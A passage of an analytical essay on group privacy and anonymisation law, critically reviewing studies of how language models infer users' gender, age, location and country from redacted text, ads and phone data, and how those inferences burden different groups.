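In her example, Adam regrets having belonged to a gang. He uploads photographs of his tattoo to a website for enthusiasts and labels it as a gang tattoo, hoping to help identify other members. A company buys the website, trains recognition software on the pictures and supplies it to the police, who detain Ben because he has the same tattoo. Adam agreed to share the pictures and approves of the result, so stronger rights for Adam would not help Ben, who never dealt with the company.

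Viljoen thinks it is misleading to compare Ben's detention to pollution, as an economist might, by treating it as a cost that falls on someone outside the transaction. The company sells predictions about people like Ben, whereas smoke is an unwanted by-product of what a factory makes.

Viljoen accepts that such data collection can be legitimate. In a hypothetical drought-prone town, a private company, Watercorp, records every household's water use and sells what it learns to advertisers and insurers. Waterorg, the public water authority, collects the same data to share out water fairly during shortages. A resident, Cate, objects to Waterorg's plan. Opting out would barely help her, because Waterorg can estimate her consumption from similar households. If many others opted out too, the plan would become less accurate, and the poorest and driest districts would suffer most. Viljoen thinks Waterorg's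 collection can be legitimate even if it is compulsory, as long as residents have a real say in its purposes and conditions.

### Equal protection and unequal harm

Ekstrand, Joshaghani and Mehrpouyan (2018), in *Privacy for All*, treat privacy as belonging to individuals but ask whether everyone gets the same amount of it. They cite a release of New York taxi records, from which someone picked out four drivers who did little work during Muslim prayer times. Although the records covered every driver, this method could single out only observant Muslims. Marwick and boyd (2018), in *Understanding Privacy at the Margins*, similarly note that people often treat privacy as uniform, although it is harder to achieve for those who are marginalised in other ways.

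They call a system fair if neither the probability of a privacy failure nor the expected risk depends on membership of a protected class, such as a race or religion. They also consider the effort people must make to be protected, since a system may protect members of a minority only if they change their lives more than other people do.

The two halves of this definition can conflict. Suppose a social network has a 2% chance of revealing any user's sexual orientation, and that exposure harms a gay user ten times as much as a straight one. The probabilities are equal, but the gay user's expected harm is ten times as high. To equalise expected harm, the network would have to cut the gay user's chance of exposure to 0.2%, and then the probabilities would differ. A network that sometimes fails cannot satisfy both conditions while the harms are unequal. Equal expected harm seems the better aim,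 because it directs protection to the people with the most to lose.

The four approaches would treat a pregnancy score like Target's differently.

| Approach | Whom it protects | What it would mean for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Group privacy | The women the shop groups together | They could object as a group to the grouping itself |
| Predictive privacy | The community | The shop would need an approved purpose to train the model, even on anonymised data |
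| Viljoen's data relations | Everyone whose data trains the model or whom it scores | A democratic body would decide whether the shop may build it, and for what |
| Fair privacy protection | Each shopper | The shop would have to check whether some groups face more exposure or worse consequences |

### Categories designed elsewhere

Ekstrand and colleagues acknowledge that they focus mainly on the United States. Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* that most research on fair algorithms has the same limitation. They interviewed 36 researchers, activists and other specialists on India and concluded that the field's usual groups, values and methods fit the country badly. The obvious omission is caste, which an address can reveal because Indian cities are segregated by caste down to the neighbourhood. An audit designed to find racial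 bias would miss this.

The data may also describe the wrong person. Many Indian women borrow a relative's phone, but researchers usually assume that each record corresponds to one person. A lender could therefore misjudge these women, like the phone-sharing borrowers in the earlier example. Sambasivan and colleagues warn that adding caste to a list of categories could be superficial where the affected communities have little influence over the people who build the software.

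Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, argue more broadly that AI can repeat colonial patterns in which vulnerable peoples bear the harms of other people's innovations. One of their examples is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that tried out its methods in elections in Kenya and Nigeria, where data-protection law was weaker than in Britain, its home country. They want researchers to question their own assumptions as they build systems, and to learn from affected communities instead of only teaching them. This is sensible advice for researchers, but it gives regulators little to enforce.

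Locally defined categories are not always safer. A gay man in Iraq, for example, would be safer under the European list of special categories than under his own parliament's laws.

### What an inference costs in different places

People can lose job opportunities because of their caste or religion even when no software is involved. In an experiment reported in 2007, Sukhadeo Thorat and Paul Attewell answered Indian job advertisements with invented applications that had equivalent qualifications but surnames suggesting different backgrounds. Compared with a high-caste Hindu name, the odds of a positive reply were about two-thirds as high for a Dalit name, from the castes once treated as untouchable, and about one-third as high for a Muslim name.

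Elsewhere the danger is violence. Taylor (2016), in *Safety in Numbers?*, points out that attackers in Rwanda in 1994 and in Kenya after the 2007 election chose their victims by group. She quotes the director of Global Pulse, a UN data project, as saying that an Indonesian phone company could tell customers' religion from how they used their phones. In Kenya's next election campaign, someone obtained records from the mobile payment service M-Pesa and used them to make people appear to support new political parties they had never chosen. Attackers there had recently killed people over their perceived affiliation, though Taylor does not report that anyone was attacked because of the M-Pesa records.

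The contrast is sharpest for sexuality. Norway fined Grindr for sharing data. In 2023 Human Rights Watch documented 20 cases in which security forces in Egypt, Iraq and Jordan used Grindr or Facebook to entrap people. Officers posed as other users and searched phones for photographs and chats. These methods take time, and software that predicted sexual orientation could give officers a list of people to start with.

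Loan apps can harm people who never borrowed. In several countries, including Kenya and India, lenders have used apps to copy borrowers' contact lists, then harassed their relatives and colleagues when a payment was late. In September 2023 Kenya's data-protection regulator fined Mulla Pride, which ran two loan apps, 2.975 million shillings (about $20,000). People had complained of threatening calls and messages from the company, which had obtained their details from others. As with Adam and Ben, the borrower's consent did not protect the people she knew. But the harm came from how the company collected debts, not from how it predicted repayment, so a rule about how data may be used could also have prevented it.

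### Complaints, trustees and assessments

Collective complaints are the most developed of the proposed tools. The GDPR lets non-profit organisations act for people who ask them to, and lets member states allow them to act without being asked. In 2022 the CJEU confirmed that a German consumer federation could sue Facebook's owner without naming anyone whose rights the company had violated. This helps people who do not know that software has profiled them, if an organisation finds out and can afford to sue. Taylor and colleagues suggest that regulators should also be able to investigate without a complaint, before processing starts.

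In 2020 an Indian government committee led by Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, went further and proposed giving communities rights over non-personal data about them, including anonymised data. A trustee would exercise these rights to secure benefits for the community and protect it from harm. But the committee also wanted companies to share data with Indian start-ups and public bodies, which would have let more organisations draw inferences. India's data-protection act of 2023 covers only personal data.

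Impact assessments could also cover groups. Before launch, a company would check which groups its model can pick out and what might happen to them in each country where it operates. Taylor and colleagues want such assessments to continue throughout the analysis, because the most serious risk may arise when someone combines two harmless datasets. The social network in the earlier example would have to notice that following a singer reveals a religion, which a team with nobody from that religion might never think to check.

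### Who speaks for the group

A group created by software has no leader and may have no common interest. Alessandro Mantelero, a contributor to *Group Privacy*, imagines a news website that classifies some readers as male conservative sports fans and adjusts what they see. One reader is pleased, another is indifferent, a third is not a conservative, and a fourth fits the description but does not want personalised news. A representative could still ask the website to disclose the classification, since that would harm none of them. Asking it to delete the model would be harder to justify to the reader who likes the personalised news.

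Giving groups rights can also silence their weaker members. Feminist scholars have long made this objection to family privacy, which can hide violence at home. Taylor and colleagues therefore want group privacy to supplement individual rights, never replace them.

They also admit that software can create and dissolve groups instantly, and that one person may belong to more than a thousand without knowing it. Floridi replies that nobody needs to list the groups in advance. If a retailer decides to reach all the pregnant women in Oxford, that decision defines the group, and the retailer can hardly deny that it exists. His answer works well when a company labels people, but less well when its software never names the trait, because the company may never have drawn up a list. Mühlhoff's proposal avoids this problem by regulating the model instead of the group.

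The most serious objection is that the state may be the threat. India's committee would have let government bodies act as trustees, and Waterorg is also a public authority. Viljoen replies that public bodies face constitutional limits that companies do not. Leaving data with companies also does not keep it from the state. US immigration agencies bought phone-location data from the company Venntel to find people to arrest, and the US military bought location data that came partly from a Muslim prayer app.

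That is a good answer where courts enforce the constitution and minorities can vote without fear. It offers little to a gay Iraqi, because a majority can democratically decide to identify and punish a minority. Mühlhoff sees a similar danger in data cooperatives, whose members could train models that others then use to discriminate against minorities. Vulnerable minorities need limits that a majority cannot easily vote away and that they can invoke as individuals. Taylor and colleagues warn that a government could otherwise assess the risk to the population as a whole and claim to have respected everyone's rights.

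## Whether removing identifiers makes data safe

A company can escape most of the duties described so far by anonymising its data. This is reasonable if nobody can be identified from the data. Otherwise, people lose their remedies but remain at risk of exposure.

People often anonymise text by redacting names, addresses and other identifying details. Whether redaction is enough depends on how the law defines "identify" and how much software can infer from the remaining words.

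### The legal tests

Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, data is anonymous if nobody can identify the person it relates to by "means reasonably likely to be used". Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on objective factors such as cost, time and available technology. Cheaper software can therefore make anonymous data personal, as Purtova warned.

In 2014 the EU's national regulators named three risks that anonymisation has to deal with, which Bloomberg Law's *The EU Article 29 Working Party’s Opinion on Privacy and Anonymity* lists:

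- Singling out: isolating the records that belong to one person.
- Linking: connecting records about the same person, within one database or across several.
- Inference: deducing something about a person from other values in the data.

The newest guidance is the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted on 7 July. Its consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The draft turns the three risks into criteria, and data that meets all of them is anonymous. Data that fails one may still be anonymous, but someone must check whether the failure makes a person identifiable.

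The EDPB defines identifying someone as distinguishing her from others in a way that makes it possible to treat her differently, even if nobody learns her name. On a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, "the person in a black suit who is also walking a dog" may identify one person. An advertising company that recognises a visitor only by her browser and screen settings has also identified her, because it can choose which advertisements she sees. For data to count as anonymous, the risk of identification must be insignificant, though not necessarily zero, for everyone in the dataset. Whether data is anonymous can also depend on who holds it, as the CJEU held in EDPS v SRB.

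Under the inference criterion, an inference counts against a dataset's anonymity only if it concerns one identifiable person, could affect her rights or interests, and depends on her own record. One way to check the last condition is to remove her record and see whether the inference still works. In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank finds in anonymised loan records that people with certain attributes often default, and then marks a new applicant with those attributes as a poor risk. The prediction is personal data about the applicant, but the old records can stay anonymous because she was never in them. The exemption for anonymous data can therefore cover the records from which a company learns a pattern, which is what Mühlhoff objected to.

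The American health privacy law, HIPAA, has a simpler test. It binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors, and HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* explains two ways they can take data outside its privacy rule. An expert can certify that the risk of identification is very small. Or the organization can delete 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, telephone numbers and most dates, as long as it has no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone (Foley & Lardner's *Office of Civil Rights Releases Guidance on De-Identification of PHI* sets out both conditions). The official guidance acknowledges that some risk remains under either method, according to JD Supra's *OCR Releases De-Identification Guidance*.

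A hospital might hold the record of a 34-year-old firefighter in Wyoming who is pregnant with twins. Her age, state, occupation and pregnancy are not on HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers, although together they might fit only one person. Under HIPAA, the hospital could share the record if it did not know that these details identified her. Under the GDPR, it would have to consider whether a colleague, a journalist or anyone else likely to obtain the record could identify her. HIPAA's list is much easier to apply, but it protects her less.

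### An unnamed employee

Inferring a trait of an anonymous author can do harm even if nobody finds out who the author is. Suppose a warehouse employs 40 women and invites its staff to comment anonymously on their working conditions. One woman writes that she has stopped lifting boxes and wishes the canteen had cheese she could eat. A model infers that she is pregnant. The manager cannot tell which woman wrote the comment, but he does not want to pay for maternity leave, so he gives the next three permanent contracts to men. The author, or any of the other 39 women, may have lost a contract because of a correct inference about someone nobody has identified.

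The GDPR's exemption for anonymous data depends on whether the person can be identified. If the manager cannot realistically find out who wrote the comment, it is probably anonymous for him, and the GDPR gives the author no right to challenge the inference. The EDPB reaches a similar result in an example where someone infers the salaries of a firm's staff but gets only one right and cannot tell which. The manager may still have broken sex discrimination law, but someone would have to prove why he chose men.

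Now suppose the staff rota shows that only one woman has stopped lifting boxes. The manager can identify her from it, so the comment is personal data whether or not he looks. The inference is then health data about her, so Article 9 applies.

An experiment in which a model correctly guesses people's traits shows that they may be harmed, but not whether the data is legally anonymous.

### What redaction leaves in the text

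In 2023, Staab and colleagues tested redaction on the 5,814 comments in the Reddit profiles they had already used to measure how accurately GPT-4 could infer the writers' traits. They used a commercial tool to detect places, people, organisations, dates, ages, numbers and sums of money and replace them with asterisks, then ran GPT-4 again. It still inferred location correctly about 55% of the time, down from about 86%, even though the tool was meant to remove every place name.

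The researchers had also rated how hard each trait was for a human to work out, from 1 (easiest) to 5.

| Difficulty for a human | GPT-4 accuracy before redaction | After redaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Redaction worked best at level 1, where people had mostly stated the fact outright. Level 4 often required a human to look something up, such as a local event, and redaction worked fairly well there because it deleted the name they would have searched for. It was much less effective at level 3, where the answer took more reasoning. After redaction, people who had stated a fact outright were better hidden than people who had only hinted at it. The level 5 result means little because the percentages are consistent with nine correct answers out of 13 before redaction and eight afterwards.

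Both GPT-4 and the redaction tool are now old. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, tested a more elaborate system called AutoProfiler, in which separate AI agents plan the work, collect a user's posts, extract traits and resolve contradictions. They ran it on tweets redacted with a similar commercial tool. With GPT-4, 88% of the traits it inferred for academic researchers and 90% of those for PhD students were correct, judging by their websites and professional profiles. There is no matching figure for the unredacted tweets, so this test does not show how much redaction helped. Academics may also be easier to profile than most people because they write explicitly about their work.

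A second test by Du and colleagues better shows what redaction misses. Using comments written for 300 invented people, they compared AutoProfiler with a tool that only picks out personal details from the text, much as redaction software does, and with the simpler 2023 method of Staab and colleagues. The last two columns both use GPT-4.

| Trait | Tool that picks out personal details | 2023 method | AutoProfiler |
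|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 21.2% | 69.4% | 80.6% |
| Location | 29.5% | 80.0% | 88.1% |
| Occupation | 40.7% | 73.9% | 95.4% |

A language model with a single prompt accounts for most of the gap on location, and the four agents add only eight points. Real comments may contain fewer clues than invented ones, but a tool cannot delete the clues to a trait it cannot find in the text. Zaman and Garimella found that deleting whole messages in which users describe themselves is not enough to make ChatGPT histories safe.

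### Advertisements and phones

Redaction helps even less when the revealing data is not something the person wrote. In 2022 Meta stopped letting advertisers target people by sensitive topics such as health causes, religious practices and political beliefs. The ads its users saw could still reveal much about them, because the software that delivers ads learns which users respond to each one.

Chen and colleagues measured this with 435,314 advertisements that a browser extension recorded for their 891 volunteers between 2021 and 2023. A model described each advertisement, drew conclusions from each browsing session and then combined those conclusions. It inferred gender correctly from 59% of single sessions, and for 75% of users when it used all their sessions.

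The model predicted gender only about 11 points better than someone could have done by always guessing the volunteers' more common gender, without looking at any advertisements. About 64% of the volunteers must have been of that gender, because always guessing the more common gender in the census was right for only 36%. The gain looks like 25 points when the model is compared with random guesses based on the census, which were right for 50%. The volunteers' politics were also unusual, since only 3% supported the party that ranked first in the researchers' national figures. The model's 40% accuracy on party preference may therefore also overstate its ability.

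Phones hold far more revealing material. For *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built an app called Priva-See and had 465 people in the United States install it. With their permission, the app uploaded their contacts, calendar, current location and ten photographs, favouring screenshots and images in folders with names like "private". Freely available models then produced five inferences about each person in under three minutes on average, and the participants rated the inferences.

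Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences as accurate, 16.7% as somewhat accurate and about 31% as inaccurate. Some inferences were very specific, such as a diagnosis of ADHD and the name of the drug the person took for it. The most common error was a wrong assumption about income, such as inferring that someone in a rich area was rich. Other incorrect inferences were true of a relative. One participant replied that her husband, not she, had the moderately high income.

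The study had no control group, which matters because vague statements are easy to agree with. Almost a quarter of the inferences were about the user "or someone close to them", and many people could accept that someone close to them has had a stressful time. If participants had also rated inferences about a stranger, the difference in ratings would have shown how much the model learned from their phones. Radway and colleagues instead cite another study in which data brokers were right 24.4% of the time, but that study tested guesses about age and gender, so the two figures are not comparable.

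Few of the inferences contained anything that redaction software would look for. Names appeared in 2.3% of them, exact addresses in 1.9%, and identifiers such as email addresses in 0.2%. Discarding every inference that contained any of these would leave more than 95% of the total.

After seeing their results, participants were less comfortable giving apps access to any of the four kinds of data, especially photographs. They were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones, so many of them minded being described wrongly more than being exposed.

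### Finding the author

Identifying a writer is harder than inferring one of their traits, and the results are weaker. Du and colleagues took the ten Reddit users whose profiles seemed easiest to identify and searched for them on LinkedIn, using inferred traits to narrow the candidates to fewer than five per user. One user matched a single LinkedIn profile by location, occupation, education and gender alone. Fewer than 5% of all the Reddit users in the study had disclosed an explicit identifier such as a name, so deleting such identifiers would have changed little.

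Researchers also report that GPT-4 named the people who wrote redacted tweets 92% of the time. Those people were well-known public figures who appeared in its training data, and the researchers told the model to look for a public figure, so the result is almost no evidence of how well it would identify ordinary users.

Du and colleagues scored each Reddit user's inferred traits and found that users who revealed more sensitive facts tended to reveal fewer identifying ones. These users may therefore be safer from someone who wants their name than from someone who only wants to know about an illness.

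Lermen and colleagues identified 226 of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, but they warn that these users were much easier to find than most people who post under a pseudonym. All 338 had linked to their real identities on their profiles, and the researchers removed the links before trying to identify them. A more realistic test used interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had partly redacted and published. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the software identified nine correctly and two incorrectly, and named nobody for the other 22. The researchers had to judge these matches themselves because they had no official list of names to check against.

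The EDPB considers a re-identification technique successful even if it works against only one person in a large dataset. By that standard, nine successes out of 33 mean the redacted interviews were not anonymous. Recital 26 also makes time and cost part of the test. AutoProfiler needed about 30 seconds and 59 cents per profile, where a human needed about an hour, and the EDPB expects AI agents to reduce time and cost further.

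### Defences and what they cost

Redaction is the only defence for which these studies give before-and-after figures. It lowered the accuracy of guesses by about 31 percentage points for location, and by 8 to 41 points depending on how openly people had stated the trait. Staab and colleagues did not measure how useful the redacted comments remained. Replacing every place, date and number with asterisks would make many of them useless for a study of rents or commuting, and GPT-4 would still get more than half of the locations right.

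A language model can instead rewrite the text to remove clues as well as names. The Reddit user who kept getting stuck "waiting for a hook turn" named no place in that comment, so a redaction tool may leave it unchanged. A model that recognises hook turns as a clue to Melbourne could write that the user often gets held up at a junction. This hides the city but makes the comment useless to anyone studying hook turns. Lermen and colleagues consider rewriting better suited to free text than older methods, though they cite evidence that revealing clues survive it. They give no figures for the protection or the loss of meaning, so it is too early to treat rewritten text as anonymous.

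Differential privacy is the one defence with a mathematical guarantee. It adds random noise to published results so that they reveal little about whether any one person's record is in the data. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record, M the procedure that produces the published result, and S any set of possible results. Then M is differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

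The number ε sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε protects people better. Suppose a shop publishes how many women in a town are on its baby registry and sets ε to 1. An outsider who thinks there is a 5% chance that her neighbour is on the registry can multiply the odds by at most e, or 2.72:

(5 / 95) × 2.72 = 0.143, and 0.143 / 1.143 ≈ 12.5%.

The standard method adds noise that changes the count by 1 on average. If ε is 0.1, the outsider can raise her estimate only to 5.5%, but the average error grows to 10. An error of that size hardly matters if the registry has 5,000 members, but it makes the count worthless if a village registry has only four. Each further result the shop publishes about the same women weakens the privacy guarantee.

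Differential privacy limits what others can learn about a person from her own record, but they can still learn about her from other people's records. It would not have protected the singer's followers in the earlier social network example, because the pattern that exposed them did not depend on any one profile. The EDPB's inference criterion has the same limit, because it also depends on what changes when one person's record is missing. Differential privacy is also hard to apply to a forum post or a patient's letter. Lermen and colleagues point out that researchers designed it for structured databases and that it does not account for software that reads free text.

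Controlled access limits who can read the text but leaves the text unchanged. A hospital might let approved researchers read patients' messages on its own computers but not copy them. Those researchers lose little, while everyone else loses the data entirely. Fewer people can draw inferences, but each of them can infer as much as before. Priva-See ran on a secure university system that deleted participants' data afterwards, and nearly half of its inferences were still accurate.

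The law gives some weight to controlled access. Under the EDPB's draft, good security can leave outsiders with no realistic way of obtaining the data, but access restrictions alone do not make the data anonymous for those who can read it. A contract that forbids re-identification is weaker than a legal ban because the parties can change or ignore it.

Lermen and colleagues suggest that public websites limit bulk downloads and detect automated copying. They did not test either measure, but one of their results suggests that showing less text would help. They matched people's comments in a large film forum with the same people's comments in smaller ones. With the software set so that 90% of its matches were correct, it found 3.1% of the people who had mentioned only one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Hiding older posts would make people harder to match,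 but readers would lose the archive that makes such forums useful.

Access controls also let an organisation respond when software improves. The EDPB advises anyone who holds anonymised data to reassess the risk periodically. If the risk has grown, a hospital that keeps patients' messages on its own computers can withdraw access, but it cannot recall copies of a redacted file it has already published.

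## Which users are exposed and which are misread

Deleting what people write about themselves protects some of them more than others. The best evidence on users outside Europe and North America comes from Zaman and Garimella, who studied 1,057 ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They conclude that a language model exposes people who fit its stereotypes and misreads those who do not. Their figures support much of this conclusion but weaken two of the study's best-known claims, that women fare worse and that the model mistakes Nigerians and Pakistanis for Westerners.

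### The donated histories

In February 2026 the researchers recruited participants through Clickworker, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each participant donated everything they had typed into ChatGPT and answered a short survey. The final group had 456 people in India, 206 in Nigeria, 205 in Brazil and 190 in Pakistan. It included 697 men and 360 women, and only 59 people were 45 or older. The participants were younger, more at ease with technology and more fluent in English than most people in their countries, so the results may not hold for other users in those countries.

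In a first pass, Llama-3.3-70B, a free language model that Meta released in 2024, flagged 34.5% of the 1.24 million donated messages as containing personal information. A quarter of the flagged messages concerned jobs or education; 1.5% gave an age and 0.3% a gender. Messages about location made up 19% of those flagged in Nigeria but 7% in Brazil, while messages about mood or personality made up 5% in Nigeria and 17% in Brazil. A filter that missed locations would therefore leave Nigerians more exposed than Brazilians.

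The same model then removed messages in which users described themselves. Its instructions gave "I am a single mom of two" as an example to remove and "How do I pay my loan?" as one to keep. After dropping anyone with ten or fewer messages, the researchers asked the model to guess each user's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining text. It had to choose one of four age brackets and either "male" or "female", but it could name any country.

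For comparison, the researchers calculated the score for always giving the most common answer. They also trained a conventional program on the users' vocabulary, writing style and topics. These are the weighted F1 scores:

| Trait | Most common answer | Trained program | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

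The model was well ahead of both baselines on gender and country. On age it barely beat the trained program, although Zaman and Garimella describe it as well ahead of both baselines.

Place names may also have raised the country score. The study's introduction describes software that removed named entities such as places, but according to its methods section, the researchers used that software only to study what people disclosed, and only on English messages. The filter that removed messages had instructions about age, gender, family, religion and background, but none about places, so a question about clinics in Lagos could have stayed in the text. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of redaction than the one by Staab and colleagues, whose tool was meant to delete every place name. The age and gender scores depend less on place names.

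### Results for each group

| Group | Users | Identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 697 | 623 (89%) |
| Women | 360 | 181 (50%) |
| Aged 18–24 | 389 | 269 (69%) |
| Aged 25–34 | 424 | 216 (51%) |
| Aged 35–44 | 185 | 65 (35%) |
| Aged 45 and over | 59 | 0 |
| India | 456 | 434 (95%) |
| Brazil | 205 | 167 (81%) |
| Nigeria | 206 | 155 (75%) |
| Pakistan | 190 | 101 (53%) |

The model needed little text to guess gender. It was right about 73% of users from the first 5% of each history, and about 76% from the whole history. It needed more text to guess country, where accuracy rose from 59% to 81%. The researchers report that the model's guesses for both traits were stable within the first 5% for the median user, but that median excludes users for whom the model never settled on the right answer.

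The model classified 165 of the 360 women (46%) as men and gave no usable answer for another 14. The figure of half in the study's summary includes those 14 women. The model also classified 56 men as women.

### What a verdict reveals

Exposure is better measured by how much the model's answer improves on a guess from the sample's gender split than by the share of each group it identifies. The model correctly identified 89% of the men and 50% of the women, but men were 66% of the sample, so guessing "male" every time would have been right for about two users in three.

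The model called 788 users male, and 623 of them were. It called 237 users female, and 181 of them were. A "male" verdict therefore raised the probability that a user was a man from 66% to 79%, while a "female" verdict raised the probability that a user was a woman from 34% to 76%. In odds, as with the basket of goods:

- "Male": (697 / 360) × (0.894 / 0.458) = 3.78, and 3.78 / 4.78 ≈ 79%.
- "Female": (360 / 697) × (0.503 / 0.080) = 3.23, and 3.23 / 4.23 ≈ 76%.

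A "male" label roughly doubles the odds that the user is male, and a "female" label multiplies the odds that the user is female by six. The model labels users "male" so readily that the label reveals little. It labels users "female" only when the evidence is fairly strong, so a correctly labeled woman loses more privacy than a correctly labeled man. In a group with equal numbers of men and women, and the same error rates, a "male" label would be right 66% of the time and a "female" label 86%.

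Zaman and Garimella cite male software developers as an example of users whose gender the model infers almost at once. The model labels them correctly, but an advertiser who already assumed that a person asking about Linux was a man learns little from the label, so these users are less exposed than the example suggests.

### Whether women bear more of the burden

The burden formula, B = (1 − r)(p·e + q·m), can combine the two kinds of error. If the harms e and m and the remedies r are the same for both sexes, only the following terms differ:

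- Women: 0.50e + 0.46m
- Men: 0.89e + 0.08m

Women bear the larger total burden only if misattribution does more than about 1.03 times as much harm as exposure. If each does one unit of harm, the burden is 0.96 for women and 0.97 for men. Doubling the harm from misattribution raises the burden to 1.42 for women and 1.05 for men. Doubling the harm from exposure instead raises it to 1.46 for women and 1.87 for men.

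The harm of being misread depends on how the inference is used. A woman whom an advertising system takes for a man may see irrelevant advertisements or miss a training course aimed at women engineers. In a hostile forum, she may be safer if people take her for a man. The harms also probably differ between the sexes. If exposure harms a woman more than about 1.8 times as much as it harms a man, she bears more of the burden even when misattribution is harmless. The gap in recall alone therefore does not establish that women are worse off, though some realistic harms would make them so.

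The model never correctly identified a user as 45 or over, so nobody in that group was exposed. Their only risk was being misread, though a 50-year-old looking for work might not mind if software takes her for 30.

### Where the wrong countries were

Zaman and Garimella write in one passage that the model mistook about a quarter of Nigerians and half of Pakistanis for Americans or Britons. Their figures support only the more careful claim in their abstract, that the model "often" misread these users as American or British.

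The model made 200 errors in identifying country: 89 for Pakistanis, 51 for Nigerians, 38 for Brazilians and 22 for Indians. The study reports how many of these answers named countries outside the sample, and the rest can be calculated from recall and precision. The model correctly identified 434 Indians with a precision of 0.88, so it answered "India" about 493 times and was wrong about 59 times. The same calculation for the other three countries gives about seven more errors.

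| Wrong answer | Number |
|---|---|
| United States | 98 |
| United Kingdom | 15 |
| India | about 59 |
| Brazil, Nigeria or Pakistan | about 7 |
| Any other country | 11 |
| No usable answer | 10 |

The United States and Britain account for 113 of the 200 errors, or about 57%. The researchers' higher figure of 91% is the share of out-of-sample answers that named those two countries, and it excludes every error that named India.

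The model misread 140 Nigerians and Pakistanis, or 35% of the two groups. Even if all 113 "American" or "British" verdicts had fallen on them, only 29% of the two groups would have been taken for Westerners. If Brazilians and Indians received as many of those verdicts as possible, the share drops to 13%. The study does not break the errors down further, but many of the roughly 59 false "India" answers probably concerned Pakistanis, who were therefore misread, but not as Westerners.

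The study also had no Western users, so every answer of "United States" was wrong. If the only evidence is that someone writes fluent English to ChatGPT, the United States might be a sensible guess, because many such people live there. To separate bias from a reasonable guess, researchers would need to include American and British histories and measure how often the model placed those users in Lagos or Karachi. The high precision scores also depend on who was sampled. The 98% for Brazil might fall if the sample included people in Portugal, and the 88% for India might fall if it included Bangladeshis.

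The researchers attribute the model's success in recognising Brazilians to Portuguese, which they call a clue that nothing could override. Yet the model recognised 193 of the 205 Brazilians from the first quarter of their histories, 188 from the first half and only 167 from the whole, while more text helped for the other three countries. Some Brazilians may have written more in English later on, but nobody has checked.

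### The reasons the model gave

Before each guess, the model wrote two or three sentences of reasoning. Zaman and Garimella sorted 600 of these explanations by theme, and a second researcher checked 60 and agreed with 92% of the labels. Four patterns recurred:

- It took technical topics, such as programming or finance, as a sign of a man.
- It took technical skill as a sign of someone in the United States or Britain.
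- It took fluent English without local slang or currency as a sign of an American.
- It took an interest in modern software as a sign of youth.

The first pattern may be partly accurate. If more men than women in the sample asked about Linux, a model that uses this clue will do better on average but will misread the women who asked about it.

It is less certain that these were the model's real reasons, because a language model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short exam answers and asked which writer was 17, which 28 and which 45. When told the correct ages, DeepSeek V4 used a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model. It was also the least accurate of the six and the most confident. Zaman and Garimella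 did not test the four patterns directly, which would mean removing the technical messages from a woman's history and checking whether the model's answer changed.

There is better evidence that models lean towards guessing "male" in general. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 212 questions that reveal nothing about the person asking, such as what to know before going on a cruise. Llama-3.3-70B, the model in the ChatGPT study, guessed that 105 of the questions came from men and 64 from women. A small version of GPT-4.1 guessed 157 men and 53 women. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaned the other way, with 57 men and 82 women, and GPT-5 almost always declined to guess. The models often cited technical vocabulary as the reason for a "male" guess and care or planning for a "female" one, which matches the first pattern.

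Panda and colleagues also found that an instruction to abstain when the evidence is weak removed nearly all guesses about gender and race. The ChatGPT study offered the model only "male" and "female", so some of the 165 women were misread because the researchers required an answer. A company that sorts its customers the same way would make the same errors.

*Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) offers weaker support. In its tests, accuracy was broadly similar across groups, but GPT-based models were worse at guessing women's age and social class than men's, and a small Llama-based model never labelled any account female. The sample was too small to be conclusive.

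### How much depends on the model

Lee chose texts that run against age stereotypes. The 17-year-old wrote formally about happiness as a concept, and the 45-year-old joked about hockey tickets. Claude Fable 5 matched the teenager to his answer in 33 of 36 trials, while DeepSeek V4 did so in 4 of 42 and usually attributed it to the 28-year-old. Across all three texts, GPT-4o from 2024 was right 25% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right 63% of the time. Three texts are too few to show how often models misjudge age, but the results show that two current models can draw very different conclusions about the same person.

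The ChatGPT study tested only one older model. A better model would probably misread fewer women, but only by identifying their sex correctly, which moves them from q to p in the burden formula. A woman engineer who did not want ChatGPT's advertisers to know her sex would not benefit from this improvement.

### Searches and videos

For 212 of the Indian participants, Zaman and Garimella also had Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories. They ran the same model on each source and obtained these weighted F1 scores:

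| Trait | YouTube viewing | YouTube searches | Google searches | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Religion | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Monthly income | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Education | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Age bracket | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
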